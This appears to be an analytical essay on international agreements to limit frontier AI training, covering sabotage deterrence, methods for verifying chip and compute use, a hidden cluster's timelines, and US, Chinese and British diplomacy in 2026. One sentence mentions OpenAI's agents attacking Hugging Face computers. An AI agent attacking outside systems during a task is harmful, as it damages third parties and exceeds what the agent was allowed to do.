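Sabotage is possible today. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months. A six-month outage would erase most of the leads developers now have over one another. But the staff would keep their knowledge, copies of a model stored elsewhere would survive, and a company with many sites would lose only part of its computing power if one were destroyed.

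A greater difficulty is knowing when to act. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient. In the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, the leader made its last four doublings in less than six weeks. A rival that took two months to confirm the danger and decide what to do would act too late. A rival that knew this might attack early, perhaps targeting a project that posed no threat. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for routine activity.

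Supporters of deterrence reply that states will threaten sabotage even without written rules. This is a good reason to set up hotlines and give clear warnings, but a weak reason to rely on threats alone. Inspections would make deterrence safer because a government that can check a rival's data centres has less reason to attack on suspicion.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
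| Who may train frontier models | nobody | licensed companies, up to a shared ceiling | any developer whose rivals tolerate it |
| AI research | banned if it advances general AI | public | secret or public, as each developer chooses |
| Existing lead in models | frozen | closed | kept until it looks decisive |
| Response to a violation | sanctions, then disruption | destruction of computers | sabotage |

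### How inspectors would look for violations

Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres do what their owners report, and that nobody has built undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods. Some, such as satellite imaging, can be used without the suspected state's permission, while others, such as inspections, need its consent or special hardware.

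A chip inventory would start from sales records. Most advanced chips end up in data centres too large to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. New chips are easier to count because inspectors can be stationed at the factory. Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If that continues, about half of all AI computing power will always be less than nine months old. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, however small their share of the total.

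Sales records can miss smuggled chips, and nobody knows how many smuggling schemes have gone undetected. Epoch AI describes a US indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 62,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in seven weeks.

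Electricity use can reveal large sites. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Ten thousand need 14 megawatts, which a factory could plausibly use. Analysts can also estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units in satellite photographs, but the estimate can be twice or half the true size. In one branch of Plan A, China hides its secret project under a hydroelectric dam, where it can get power without drawing on the public grid.

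Inspections inside declared sites are harder to design than a chip count. According to a UN brief (2025), inspectors can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, where computing power is and how much of it is used for training. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware in data centres and build a site that both sides trust to analyse the results.

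Companies could still mislabel what they use their chips for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips perform. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing power, a developer with a million H100s could misreport the work of 60,000. Cheating inside declared sites could then be a bigger problem than the 1.5 percent of chips that investigators never find.

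Insiders may notice activity that monitoring instruments don't detect. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so governments could interview many of them and reward whistleblowers. If each of 500 people in a secret project independently had a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent after one year and 95 percent after three. With 50 people, it would be 26 percent after three years.

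History is less encouraging than this arithmetic. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In a police state, colleagues do not decide independently of one another whether to reveal a secret. Governments can also ignore evidence. An unexplained difference in a chip count might be a clerical error or a sign of a secret project, and leaders who want an agreement to survive have a reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

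### How long a hidden cluster would need

An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A hidden cluster of *N* chips therefore needs

*C* / (3.4 × 10^19 × *N*) days

for a training run of *C* operations. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about ten months and one of 10^27 FLOP takes eight years.

A patient cheater could do better by waiting for more efficient algorithms before it starts training. If the compute needed falls by a factor *a* each year, and the run would take *T* years today, waiting *w* years makes the total

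*w* + *T* / *a^w*.

The table gives the shortest total time to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Methods do not improve | Compute needed falls 1.5-fold a year | Compute needed falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 80 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 8 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |

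Finding nine tenths of a 10,000-chip cluster delays the cheater by almost six years if algorithms improve slowly, but by only about two if they improve quickly. A treaty that finds most of the chips but allows research to continue therefore loses much of its protection within a few years, which supports MIRI's case for restricting research.

But the table covers only one successful training run. To go beyond the legal frontier, a secret project would also need experiments and new ideas. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects it would take more than a decade for a project using the hidden 1.5 percent of China's chips to gain a decisive advantage.

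Greenblatt's formula gives a similar result. In the scenario, the hidden project has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, while legal AI research would otherwise use about 100 million. With a two-hundredth of the computing power and the same research labour, the project's software would improve at 9 percent of the usual speed, so a year of frontier research would take it about 11 years. If it also had only a tenth of the labour, the same research would take almost 40 years.

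But those times could be much shorter if the project learned from published research or stole a model. If it stole the weights of a model just below the legal ceiling, it would need to complete only the last step of development. The closer the ceiling is to AI that can do research by itself, the less a shortage of chips protects everyone else from the project.

A state that openly broke the agreement could move faster still. If it expelled the inspectors and seized a million H100s from its own licensed data centres, it could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the world would lose most of the benefits of existing AI.

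### Whether the enforcing states would keep a lead

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The coalition would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement and could punish them for trying to catch up. The United States and China would keep most of the world's chips, the best existing models and the most knowledge of everyone else's work. Unless other members had a veto, the two could also agree to loosen the limits for themselves.

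The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a discouraging precedent. It recognised five states as nuclear powers and obliged them to pursue disarmament in good faith, but all five still have nuclear weapons. The treaty also helped keep most other countries from getting them, which protected the five states' lead.

Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. But Alexander describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so their benefits would depend on the continued goodwill of Washington and Beijing. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours the United States more strongly. It proposes a joint project in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and half the data centres, and countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought says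 it expects this arrangement to entrench American dominance. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, whose leaders would all have access to kill switches in the data centres. These limits would restrain the United States within the project but do little for countries outside it.

An agreement could therefore prevent any one developer from dominating and still give a small group of states a lasting lead over everyone else. The balance between the United States and China would depend on chips, where the United States now leads by about seven to one. If each country could put all its chips into one training run, and compute and algorithms together improved elevenfold a year, as in the ceiling example, the United States would start any new race with an advantage worth about ten months of progress. China would probably demand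 a limit on that difference, or wait to sign until its own chip industry had narrowed it.

### What governments did in 2026

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles, though experts saw room for cooperation on shared dangers such as cyberattacks.

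Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next talks due by November. Beijing confirmed both the following day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

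The channel does not slow any developer down, so it does not change the American lead. It could still help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a company's agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing took it for sabotage.

China's public position is more favourable to international rules than Trump's. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But none of these statements commits China to limiting training or admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

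Britain wants a wider agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would seek common principles and standards to provide transparency and access, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports. On November 30 he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

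UK Prime Minister Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures resemble the White House Accord and American state laws more than MIRI's draft or Plan A, so they would have little effect on who leads. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament. The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing.

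IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either side commits to a limit. Alexander expects the monitoring hardware for Plan A to take another one to two years. If a crisis led to an agreement in early 2027, inspectors would have to begin with sales records, electricity bills and visits to the data centres they already knew about.
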